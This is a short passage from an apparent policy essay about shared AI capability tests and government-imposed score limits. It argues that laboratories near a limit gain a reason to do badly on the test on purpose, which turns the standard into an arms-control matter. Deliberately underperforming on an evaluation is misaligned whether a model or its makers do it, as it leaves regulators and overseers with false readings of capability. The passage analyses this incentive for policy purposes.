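The rows can also affect one another. Rival laboratories can easily agree on a common test while nothing depends on the result, because they gain from comparing scores. Once governments attach a limit to the score, every laboratory near the limit has a reason to do badly on the test, and the technical standard becomes part of an arms agreement. Negotiators who want both a test and a limit may do better to settle the test first and let the laboratories get used to it. Even then, they should expect the same engineers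 to argue over the test again when the limit takes effect.
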